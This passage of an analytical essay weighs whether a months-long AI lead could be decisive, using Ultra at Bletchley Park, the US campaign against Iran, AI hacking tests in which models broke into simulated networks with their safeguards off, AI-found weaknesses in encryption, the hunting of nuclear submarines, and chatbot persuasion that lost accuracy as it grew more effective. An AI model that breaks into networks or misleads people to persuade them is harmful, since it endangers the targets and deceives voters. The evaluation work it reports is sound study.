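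Some of this speed probably affected the fighting itself. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said that AI had cut the time needed to get a warning to a pilot from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, and he credited it with saving many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless, so this kind of gain can matter more than a faster report to Congress. Conley did not say how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost.

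The effect on the war's outcome is much less clear. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

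Both accounts can be true, because damaging an enemy's weapons is different from making it stop fighting. *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026) concludes from the campaign that airpower is essential but insufficient. More strikes also do little good if the information behind them is wrong. On the first day, a strike on a school in Minab killed at least 156 civilians, most of them children. O'Connor cites reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

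The military, like a company that speeds up one step of its work, is now limited by the remaining steps. Software can select a target in seconds, but factories still have to replace the missiles used. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the military is good at tactical uses of AI but had not yet connected its supply data well enough to prepare for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days.

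The US campaign against Iran counts against the view that an AI lead of months is decisive. The United States had a far larger AI lead over Iran than it has over China, and overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons, but still did not get a conclusive result. The campaign is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's scenario, which involves much more capable AI and entirely new weapons. The campaign's means were also limited, since even perfect targeting is not enough to occupy a country or replace its government.

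### When the military payoff comes first

Military gains can come before economic ones when an armed force already has most of what it needs to use a new technology. Existing aircraft could carry the atomic bomb, and Claude could use the data and networks of the US military's Maven system. A government will also pay for a capability that no business would find profitable, and only one military unit has to use it successfully. Some cyber operations could produce early gains because a small team can carry them out with computers it already owns.

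War shortens the delay further because militaries are under pressure to change and quickly learn what works. The first months may still be the worst time to depend on a new method, as American carrier crews discovered in 1942. If AI's main military value comes from large drone fleets, new kinds of units or more productive weapons factories, even a country at war would probably need a year or more to get it. A six-month lead is less than half the fifteen months the US Navy needed to fix its carrier doctrine, and the navy already had the ships, the pilots and two decades of practice.

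## What does Bletchley Park show about a narrow technical lead?

Codebreaking is a good example of a narrow channel because a single office can read an enemy's messages without any change in the rest of the economy. During World War II, the British codebreaking center at Bletchley Park read much of Germany's secret radio traffic, producing intelligence known as Ultra. Historians have dated and measured Ultra's use in detail, so we can see how long it took to help and roughly how much it helped.

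The German armed forces relied mainly on the Enigma machine, which looked like a typewriter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and a set of turning rotors to light up a different letter. As Copeland explains in *Enigma*, operators could set up a three-rotor machine in more than a million billion ways, and they changed the basic settings every day. Capturing a machine therefore did little good unless the codebreakers could also find the day's settings.

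To find them, the codebreakers needed a "crib," a guess at part of the original message, such as the standard opening of a weather report. A machine called the bombe then tried one rotor position after another and ruled out those that could not have turned the crib into the intercepted text.

### How long each breakthrough took to matter

Polish codebreakers had worked out the wiring of the German Enigma rotors mathematically, and by 1938 they had their own search machine. They shared their methods with Britain and France in late July 1939, about five weeks before the war. According to Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, the British received an Enigma machine and five rotors in August. Work on the British bombe began in October, and the prototype arrived in the spring of 1940 (Smith 2014, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*).

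By then Bletchley was regularly reading German air force messages, but the armed forces could not use them. Harry Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, blames a lack of secure procedures and expertise. Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. He finds no basis for claims that Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted messages, helped in the Battle of Britain. It began to contribute only in the spring of 1941, for example by helping British troops retreat from Greece in good order.

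Naval Enigma was harder to break. The German navy chose three rotors from a set of eight instead of five, so there were 336 possible rotor orders (8 × 7 × 6) instead of 60 (5 × 4 × 3), and a full bombe run took more than five times as long. Hut 8, the section responsible, solved its first naval messages in June and July 1940, but the Germans had sent them in April. Material captured in a commando raid in early 1941 let Hut 8 read more messages, again mostly too late to be useful.

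The Royal Navy then seized two German weather ships to get the settings for June and July 1941. Hut 8 could finally read messages without delay, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, used them to steer convoys around the U-boats. From August, Hut 8 could find the settings without captured lists.

Bletchley's most advanced machine, the electronic computer Colossus, came into use late in the war, in February 1944. It sped up work on the teleprinter messages between Berlin and its senior generals, which used a different and more complex cipher. Bletchley had been reading one of these teleprinter links regularly since May 1943, and in March 1944 Bletchley broke the link to the German commander in western Europe. In late May, Ultra revealed that German reinforcements were moving into Normandy, in time for the Allies to change their plans for the landings at Utah beach. Ultra had several sources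 that spring, so Colossus was only partly responsible for this warning.

| Technical success | Military use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Polish machine reaches Britain, August 1939 | Retreat from Greece, April 1941 | 20 months |
| First bombe, spring 1940 | Retreat from Greece, April 1941 | About a year |
| First naval messages solved, June 1940 | Convoys rerouted, June 1941 | About a year |
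| Naval messages read without delay, June 1941 | Convoys rerouted, June 1941 | Weeks at most |
| U-boat cipher broken again, December 1942 | Convoys rerouted, December 1942 | Days |
| Colossus in use, February 1944 | Plans for Utah beach changed, May 1944 | About three months |

The long delays came at the beginning, when Bletchley could read only some messages, often late, and the armed forces were still learning to use them. Once both problems were solved, new access to a cipher produced benefits within days.

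### The organization behind the speed

According to Copeland, Bletchley grew from about thirty people in September 1939 to almost 9,000 by 1945. Lamont (2012), in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, puts the staff at 10,000. Bletchley depended on a separate interception service, whose stations in Britain picked up about 40,000 enciphered messages in November 1942.

Hut 8 found the day's settings for naval messages, and another section translated the decrypts and sent them by teleprinter to the Admiralty's intelligence center in London. There, Rodger Winn and about three dozen staff worked around the clock to estimate where each U-boat was heading, according to HistoryNet.

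This system could work very quickly. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, describes convoy SC48, which was crossing from Nova Scotia to Liverpool in October 1941. On the morning of October 12, Bletchley found the settings for October 10. At 10:40 it warned the Admiralty that four U-boats threatened the convoy, and by 13:15 the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later the convoy met another U-boat by chance and lost three ships. Bletchley had decrypted that U-boat's instructions 26 hours too late.

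Bombes were a bottleneck for years. In the summer of 1940, Alan Turing, who had designed the first one, said ten would be enough to break naval Enigma and keep it broken. A year later there were only six, and Hut 8 had to share them with the section working on army and air force messages. Each cost about £7,500 and needed about ten operators and mechanics. Smith calculates that twelve machines cost as much as paying 225 codebreakers for a year. He also finds that managers were often indifferent to machines until a crisis forced them to act, and had no proper system for sharing the bombes until 1942.

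In *Decoding Organization* (2012), Christopher Grey finds that Bletchley became much more like a factory between 1940 and 1942. The machine rooms ran on routine and close supervision, but codebreakers and translators kept many of the habits of a university. The deputy head, Nigel de Grey, wrote in 1943 that anyone who proposed such an organization would be sent for "a rest cure in an asylum," but he considered it a success.

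Even this narrow channel needed a large complementary investment. That investment produced results sooner than factory electrification did, partly because it involved thousands of people instead of a whole economy, and because it could help before the reorganization was finished. The first great success against the U-boats came in mid-1941, when Bletchley had only a few bombes and had not yet decided how to share them.

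Ultra's value also depended on having forces that could act on it. In May 1941 the British knew the full German plan for attacking Crete well in advance, and they inflicted heavy losses but still lost the island. In the summer of 1942, British commanders in North Africa began to receive better intelligence than any other army had in a land campaign during the war. Hinsley thinks this intelligence kept the German general Erwin Rommel out of Cairo, but the commanders didn't learn to use it in time to save Tobruk.

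Rerouting convoys required much less of the armed forces. The navy already organized merchant ships into convoys and could radio them new orders, and a convoy that avoided the U-boats did not have to defeat them.

### How many ships did it save?

In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December the average was 120,000 tons. If losses had stayed at the earlier rate, the Allies would have lost about 970,000 more tons over those six months (6 × 162,000). Hinsley cites a higher estimate of 1.5 million tons saved, or about 350 ships, which accounts for the larger number of U-boats at sea in the second half of the year.

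A before-and-after comparison can't show that Ultra caused the whole improvement. Convoys also began to have escorts for the entire crossing in 1941, according to *Third Period Start of Wolf Packs*, from a US Navy history of anti-submarine warfare. Germany also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean, although Hinsley traces that decision indirectly to Ultra, which had helped the British sink supply ships there. Erskine accepts that rerouting saved hundreds of thousands of tons of shipping but calls estimates of 1.5 to 2 million over-simplistic. Oehlen plots the number of ships sunk each month and sees surprisingly little change when Bletchley first broke the cipher.

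For the later part of the war, Oehlen has much better evidence. He digitized 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and matched them with the records of 676 U-boats. U-boats whose positions had just appeared in a decrypt sank about 80 percent fewer merchant ships over the next several days than others on patrol at the same time.

The Allies could also locate a U-boat roughly from its radio signal, without reading the message. But Oehlen finds no similar drop after messages that contained no position, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered. A U-boat might report its position after using up its torpedoes in an attack, when it would be less dangerous whether or not the Allies read the message. Leaving out messages that mentioned convoys gives similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

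Another test comes from the German navy's practice of changing the inner settings of its Enigma machines only on odd-numbered dates, which left the codebreakers less to work out on even ones. On even dates, they found the settings about eight hours sooner, and U-boats hit 23 percent fewer merchant ships. When Bletchley could not read the cipher, the difference between odd and even dates was only 6 percent of average losses, too small to distinguish from chance. But average losses were much higher in those periods, so the difference in the number of ships was about the same, which makes this test only suggestive.

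Oehlen estimates that Ultra saved 421 merchant ships from December 1942 to the end of the war, 322 through rerouting and 99 because the Allies sank U-boats that would otherwise have attacked again. U-boats sank 601 ships in that period, so by this estimate Ultra prevented about 40 percent of the roughly 1,020 losses that would have occurred without it. The estimate assumes that the Allies would have fought the same campaign without Ultra. Higher losses might have led them to build more escorts, and might also have left fewer ships for U-boats to sink.

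By March 1943 there were so many U-boats in the North Atlantic that rerouting could no longer keep convoys away from them, and losses came close to a level that would have cut Britain's supply line. The Allies won the campaign that spring by fighting the U-boats around the convoys, with more escorts, long-range aircraft, better radar and small aircraft carriers. Hinsley thinks Ultra made this offensive far more effective, but says the offensive would have been impossible without the new equipment.

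### How the lead disappeared, and why it came back

On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages for more than ten months. Bletchley had already worked out the rotor's wiring the previous December, but the U-boats had also received a separate cipher and a new codebook for weather reports, which took away the codebreakers' cribs (guessed plaintext used to break messages).

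In October 1942, British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 near Port Said in Egypt and recovered the new weather codebook. Two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, died. Hut 8 used the codebook to discover that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the old three-rotor one. A typical bombe run took about 17 hours. If the Germans had used all 26 positions of the fourth rotor, a run would have taken 442 hours, or more than 18 days, too late to reroute convoys. On December 13, Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

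Shipping losses were very high during the Ultra blackout. U-boats sank 129 ships in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August (Keegan 2007, *The Battle of the Atlantic*). But the United States had just entered the war and for months refused to organize convoys along its coast, so the loss of Ultra explains only part of the damage.

Germany was reading British messages at the same time. Its naval codebreakers had broken the cipher the Allies used for Atlantic convoys, and in December 1942 they read 80 percent of the messages sent in it. Sometimes they learned of a convoy's new course 10 to 20 hours before it turned. The British did not fully secure these signals until June 1943. In North Africa, the Germans also helped Rommel by reading the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo for the first half of 1942. Neither side was ahead in every cipher, and both trusted a system that the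 other had broken.

The Allies worked hard to preserve that trust. The Admiralty banned attacks that might make the Germans suspicious, and the British spread a rumor that a new radar could detect U-boats from very far away. Sometimes the Allies acted on a decrypt only if a patrol plane or a radio bearing had also revealed the target.

Oehlen finds that the Allies sank only about one extra U-boat for every 90 decrypts that gave a position. He thinks they deliberately held back to protect the secret, especially the British, who had more to lose if Germany changed its ciphers. He accepts that a shortage of ships and aircraft could explain part of this pattern. The Allies could reroute convoys more freely, because a U-boat crew that found no ships could not tell why.

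The Germans suspected several times that Enigma had been broken, but their investigations always cleared it. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, learned that the Allies had broken it only about thirty years later. German security improvements could badly damage Allied codebreaking, as they did in 1942, but Germany never replaced Enigma.

### Did Ultra decide the war?

Hinsley dismisses the claim that Ultra won the war by itself. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and as far as he knew, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without any. The United States had joined the war by the end of 1941, and he thinks the Allies would have won after that even without Ultra.

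Hinsley thinks Ultra shortened the war considerably. Without it, he argues, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to reopen the Mediterranean. U-boats would also have delayed the buildup of troops and supplies in Britain. He concludes that the invasion of France would probably have been delayed from 1944 to 1946. Elsewhere he estimates that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years, but Grey notes that Hinsley called this kind of reasoning difficult and dubious.

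John Ferris, who wrote the authorized history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, thinks Ultra made victory easier and brought it several months sooner. "Intelligence never wins a war on its own," he told the BBC, in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* (2020). In an interview that MyJoyOnline republished, he called any larger claim unrealistic. In a passage reprinted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, Keegan concludes that the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without the codebreakers. He gives more credit to the merchant seamen who kept sailing and the escort crews who fought back.

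Bell (2001), reviewing W. J. R. Gardner's *Decoding History*, says earlier accounts often exaggerated Ultra's importance because historians could not write about it until 1974 and then rushed to add it to the story. But Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, quoted by HistoryNet, consider the fight against the U-boats the only episode of the war in which "intelligence alone had a decisive impact on military operations."

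Part of this disagreement arises because Hinsley estimates how long the invasion of France would have been delayed without Ultra, while Ferris estimates how much longer the war would have lasted. A two-year delay to the invasion need not have meant two more years of war, because the Soviet army was already driving the Germans back and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Hinsley raises both points and says nobody can know what would have happened. Erskine thinks that without the codebook from U-559, the invasion would probably have been delayed until 1945. An estimate that Ultra shortened the war by several months to a year is therefore easier to defend than an estimate of two to four years.

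Ultra was an important contribution to a victory that the Allies would probably have won anyway, and it never came close to giving Britain a decisive strategic advantage. The first period in which Bletchley read U-boat messages promptly lasted eight months, slightly longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. In that time the British may have saved a million tons of shipping, but Germany kept building U-boats and was sinking more ships than ever by the following summer.

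The second period lasted almost two and a half years because the Germans never found out they were behind. China already knows American AI is ahead and is working to catch up, so a similar advantage would probably last that long only if the United States could hide how it was using AI.

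## Which uses of AI could pay off without economy-wide adoption?

Bletchley Park needed thousands of people before Britain could get the full benefit of reading German messages. Some narrow channels for AI might need far less. Four questions help to compare them:

1. What does the use need besides the AI itself?
2. Does one organization already have those things?
3. How soon does the effect arrive?
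4. How fast can a rival adapt?

The first three show whether a channel avoids the delay AI faces in the wider economy, and the fourth shows how long the benefit lasts. A channel can do well on all four without bringing a decisive strategic advantage, because a nuclear power that has lost its secrets or its electricity can still retaliate.

### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, partly by having them attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has automated security controls. In earlier tests, the designers had planted a weakness for the models to find, but they did not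 plant one in Zero Energy.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, roughly a year's pay for one experienced security engineer.

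Progress has been very fast since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI found. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, a country six months ahead can automate hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its rival can (2^(6/4.7)).

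The test of Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than to break into one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI considers the result a minimum, because the models can probably do more than this test required.

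The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category. A government's best-protected systems may therefore still be out of reach, although these figures do not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

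Network break-ins do well on the first three questions. They require computers, a connection to the target, and people who know what they want from it. A large intelligence agency has all of these, and the effect can come within hours or days.

### Why break-ins seldom decide wars

Many scholars of cyber conflict doubt that cyberattacks are decisive. In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that the damage is usually temporary, so an attacker gains little without forces ready to exploit the disruption. In "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. A fast operation tends to do little damage or escape the attacker's control, while a powerful one needs long preparation, during which the target may discover it.

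Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine mostly support them. In December 2015, after at least six months inside power companies' networks, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Technicians restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. In February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before its invasion began. But replacement Starlink terminals started arriving within days, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's "Invisible Digital Front" (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found no measurable effect on the battlefield.

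This research describes human hackers, and AI weakens its claims about speed. If a model can do months of preparation in a day, an attacker can also prepare hundreds of operations at once, which might do more damage than any single attack. But the attacker might have less control over them, because nobody can closely supervise hundreds of attacks at once. AI does less to answer Gartzke's objection, because technicians can still restart a power station, and the attacker still needs an army, or at least a credible threat, to turn a week of confusion into a lasting gain.

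### Defenders have the same models

Defenders can find flaws with the same models attackers use. In a two-week trial on a copy of its research platform, AISI used such models to find and fix several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, received more than a thousand security fixes in October.

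However, attackers can put AI to work more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in September. Chismon quoted security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker doesn't need anyone's permission to try something. A hospital that wants to repair its records system has to find a time when doctors can do without it, and somebody has to take the blame if the repair goes wrong. Defense therefore depends more on complementary investment than attack does.

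So far, AI seems to have increased the number of cyberattacks more than their quality. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Cheap open-weight models are one reason such attacks now cost less.

The leader may also have exclusive access to a given level of skill for only a short time. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* TechInformed reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated network attack, though the network was weakly defended and had no human defenders.

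In those months, a government could steal a rival's military plans, learn its negotiating position, disrupt its supply lines at the start of a war or sabotage its AI projects. But hacking can also shrink a lead, because a follower that steals the leader's best model immediately catches up in everything except the chips to run it.

### Breaking codes

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Engineers expect future quantum computers to solve the problems behind most of the public-key encryption used today, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" standards. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

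On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results from an internal version of Claude. Three support the security of lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that its cost grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than an exponential cost would. For a problem of size n, compare

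exponential cost: 2^n

quasi-polynomial cost: n^(log₂ n).

Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the first by 2^256, a 78-digit number, but the second by only 2^17, or about 131,000.

These formulas describe growth and leave out fixed overhead, which is enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and add security in a different way, which avoids the kind of growth the attack exploits most. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems much more easily. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remains confident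 in the new standards and wants organizations to switch faster.

Other discoveries are more urgent. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies said that AI companies had told the government about findings that affect some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's NCSC, said that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. He expects only governments to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Press reports cited in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attribute the findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

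Officials have not said which systems are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He is an experienced cryptography engineer, but this claim does not appear in the NSA's guidance.

How soon such a discovery becomes useful depends on the computer it needs. If it needs a large quantum computer, codebreakers must wait until someone builds one. If it works on ordinary computers, an agency such as the NSA already has the machines, the intercepted messages and the analysts, and could start reading the messages within weeks. Whitehouse declined to say which kind of computer the discovery needs.

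### Slow adoption also leaves the defender exposed

Replacing encryption takes years because it is built into so many browsers, bank terminals, satellites and weapons, and the NSA warns that some equipment will need new hardware. An American executive order from June sets deadlines four to nine years away, in 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

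Slow adoption in the economy protects the follower, but in codebreaking it helps the leader, because the target is the one that has to replace its vulnerable encryption. A country that found a practical attack six months before its rival could keep reading some of the rival's messages for years, even after the rival knew about the attack. It could also read old messages it had recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

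Both sides are exposed, though, because Chinese and American systems rely on similar mathematics. China's SM2 standard, for example, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If a weakness affects all such curves, each country can read the other's unrepaired systems once both have found it. The leader's advantage is then the time before the follower makes the same discovery, plus any head start in replacing its own encryption.

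A government also has to choose between secrecy and defense. Britain kept Ultra secret for decades, but the NSA's advice to abandon certain systems gave its rivals a strong hint about where to look, though keeping quiet would have left American companies exposed. Soghoian (2026) also warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed replacement could knock important systems offline.

About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, so codebreakers are losing much of the easiest material. Armed forces also protect many of their most sensitive links with secret keys delivered in advance, which an attack on public-key encryption would not reveal. Codebreaking could still expose a diplomat's instructions, a weapons supplier's designs or the movement of military supplies. Its value in war would again depend on having forces that could use the information.

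### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Locating submarines and mobile missiles is the narrow use of AI that matters most to the claim that a short lead could be decisive. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons at sea or on trucks so that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. To disarm such a country, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of these hidden weapons at almost the same time.

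Suppose a country has N mobile launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p^N. With 100 launchers, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher in a hidden force of about 100, an attacker would face a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. Missile defenses might stop a few surviving missiles, so the strike could be slightly less complete. They would help less against a missed submarine, because a modern Russian one carries 16 missiles. The 63 percent figure also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but one good sensor could expose many launchers and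 one good trick could hide many. Either way, the attacker could not be sure of its odds before trying.

Some experts think nuclear forces are becoming easier to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons have made hiding much less reliable. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), found that the United States had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War more successfully than most people realized. AI would help analyze sensor data, for example by picking out a submarine's faint sound or detecting that a truck has moved between two satellite images.

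But the American tracking relied on underwater microphones, patrol aircraft and specially trained submarine crews, which took decades to build. The Soviet Union learned about the tracking partly from the spy John Walker, then built quieter submarines and kept its missile submarines closer to home. Mobile land-based missiles are also hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the value of a large technological lead, the coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles while it had complete control of the air. The US Air Force's own study could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

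Sensors have improved enormously since then, but besides AI, an attacker still needs nearly continuous coverage of huge areas, secure links from sensors to weapons, and weapons that arrive before the target moves. The American armed forces have some of this equipment, but building the rest would take years, even with perfect software.

The rival could also move its launchers more often, build decoys or prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack, all of which would take much less time than building a new submarine. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that is hiding, because it can also produce convincing false signals. It is unclear which side AI will help more, but the attacker needs near-perfect results because the hidden force needs only a few survivors to retaliate.

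A hacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. That would avoid having to find the launchers, but nuclear command networks have backups and are usually separate from the internet. Some forces can also act if they lose contact. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

In a 2018 RAND paper, Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that a country might take greater risks if it merely believed its nuclear forces had become vulnerable. It might put those forces on higher alert, or use them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. An AI lead in finding hidden weapons could therefore provoke a war even if the lead was too small to be decisive.

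### Persuading voters

Political persuasion needs little besides a good model and an audience, and the companies that run popular chatbots have both. In "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations shifted opinions, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

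Changing an opinion in an experiment is easier than changing a vote. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Chatbots may do better because they can answer each person's objections, but people have to choose to talk to them, and the other side can use them too. China also blocks most American chatbots, so the United States would struggle to use them against its main rival. Persuasion could tip a close election or weaken support for a war, but it could not disable an army, and it would work only as fast as elections and public debate allow.

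### Which channels escape the delay?

This ranking starts with the uses of AI that depend least on slow complementary investment. It leaves out AI research done by AI, which also needs only one organization but works by enlarging the lead.

| Channel | Does one organization have what it needs? | Time to first effect | Rival's time to adapt | What it could decide | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
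| 1. Network break-ins | Yes, a large intelligence agency | Hours to days | Weeks to months | A theft of secrets, the first days of a battle | A long war |
| 2. Codebreaking | Yes, unless it needs a quantum computer | Weeks, or many years with a quantum computer | Years | A negotiation, a campaign that depends on secrecy | A war without strong forces |
| 3. Persuasion | Yes, a chatbot company | Days for opinions, months or years for policy | Days to months | A close election | A military contest |
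| 4. Finding nuclear forces | Only in part | Probably years | Hours for dispersal, years for new submarines | Possibly dominance | Anything, if enough weapons survive |

The times are rough judgments. Network break-ins come first because AISI has measured models doing most of the work of a break-in. Nobody outside a few governments and companies knows whether the secret codebreaking results are practical. If those results work on ordinary computers, codebreaking would be more valuable than break-ins, because the target would need years to repair its systems.

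The faster a use of AI produces results, the less decisive it tends to be. Break-ins and codebreaking can produce results within a six-month lead, but they leave a rival's nuclear weapons in place. Finding those weapons could in principle bring dominance, but it needs hardware that takes much longer than six months to build. If a country had already spent ten years deploying satellites and underwater sensors, and lacked only software good enough to interpret the data, it might install a better model in weeks. A lead of a few months would then matter far more than it does today.

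## Could automated AI research lengthen a short lead?

The argument from slow payoffs applies to organizations that have to rebuild themselves around AI. An AI laboratory doesn't have to, because it already has the chips, engineers and habit of working with AI. It can also use a new model before any customer can buy it, and because its work is AI research, a better model helps it build the next one. A laboratory could therefore make faster progress within weeks, while banks and hospitals were still planning their first projects.

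This objection to the argument is the hardest to answer. It could undermine the third premise, that rivals match the leader within months, even if the rest of the economy took forty years to adopt AI.

### How six months can become twenty-four

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI takes over its research and makes its progress four times faster. Six months later, the follower reaches the capability level the leader had when it automated. By then the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace (6 × 4), so the capability gap is four times larger.

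What happens next depends on how much the follower speeds up when it automates its own research. Twelve months after the leader automated, the possibilities are:

| Follower's pace once it automates | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the old pace | 24 | 6 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 39 | 26 months |
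| No faster than before | 42 | 42 months |

In the top row, the lead is still six calendar months, so the third premise holds. But those months now contain two years' worth of progress, which is all Aschenbrenner's scenario requires. In the other rows, the lead itself grows, so the third premise fails.

Real automation is more gradual than this. A follower that stays six months behind also gets each improvement in research tools six months late, so the gap always equals the leader's progress over the past six months. The gap widens only when the leader speeds up.

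### How much faster is AI research now?

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share as 80 percent, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives it as over 90 percent. But code output is a poor measure of research progress. The software company described earlier doubled its code output and then ran short of reviewers.

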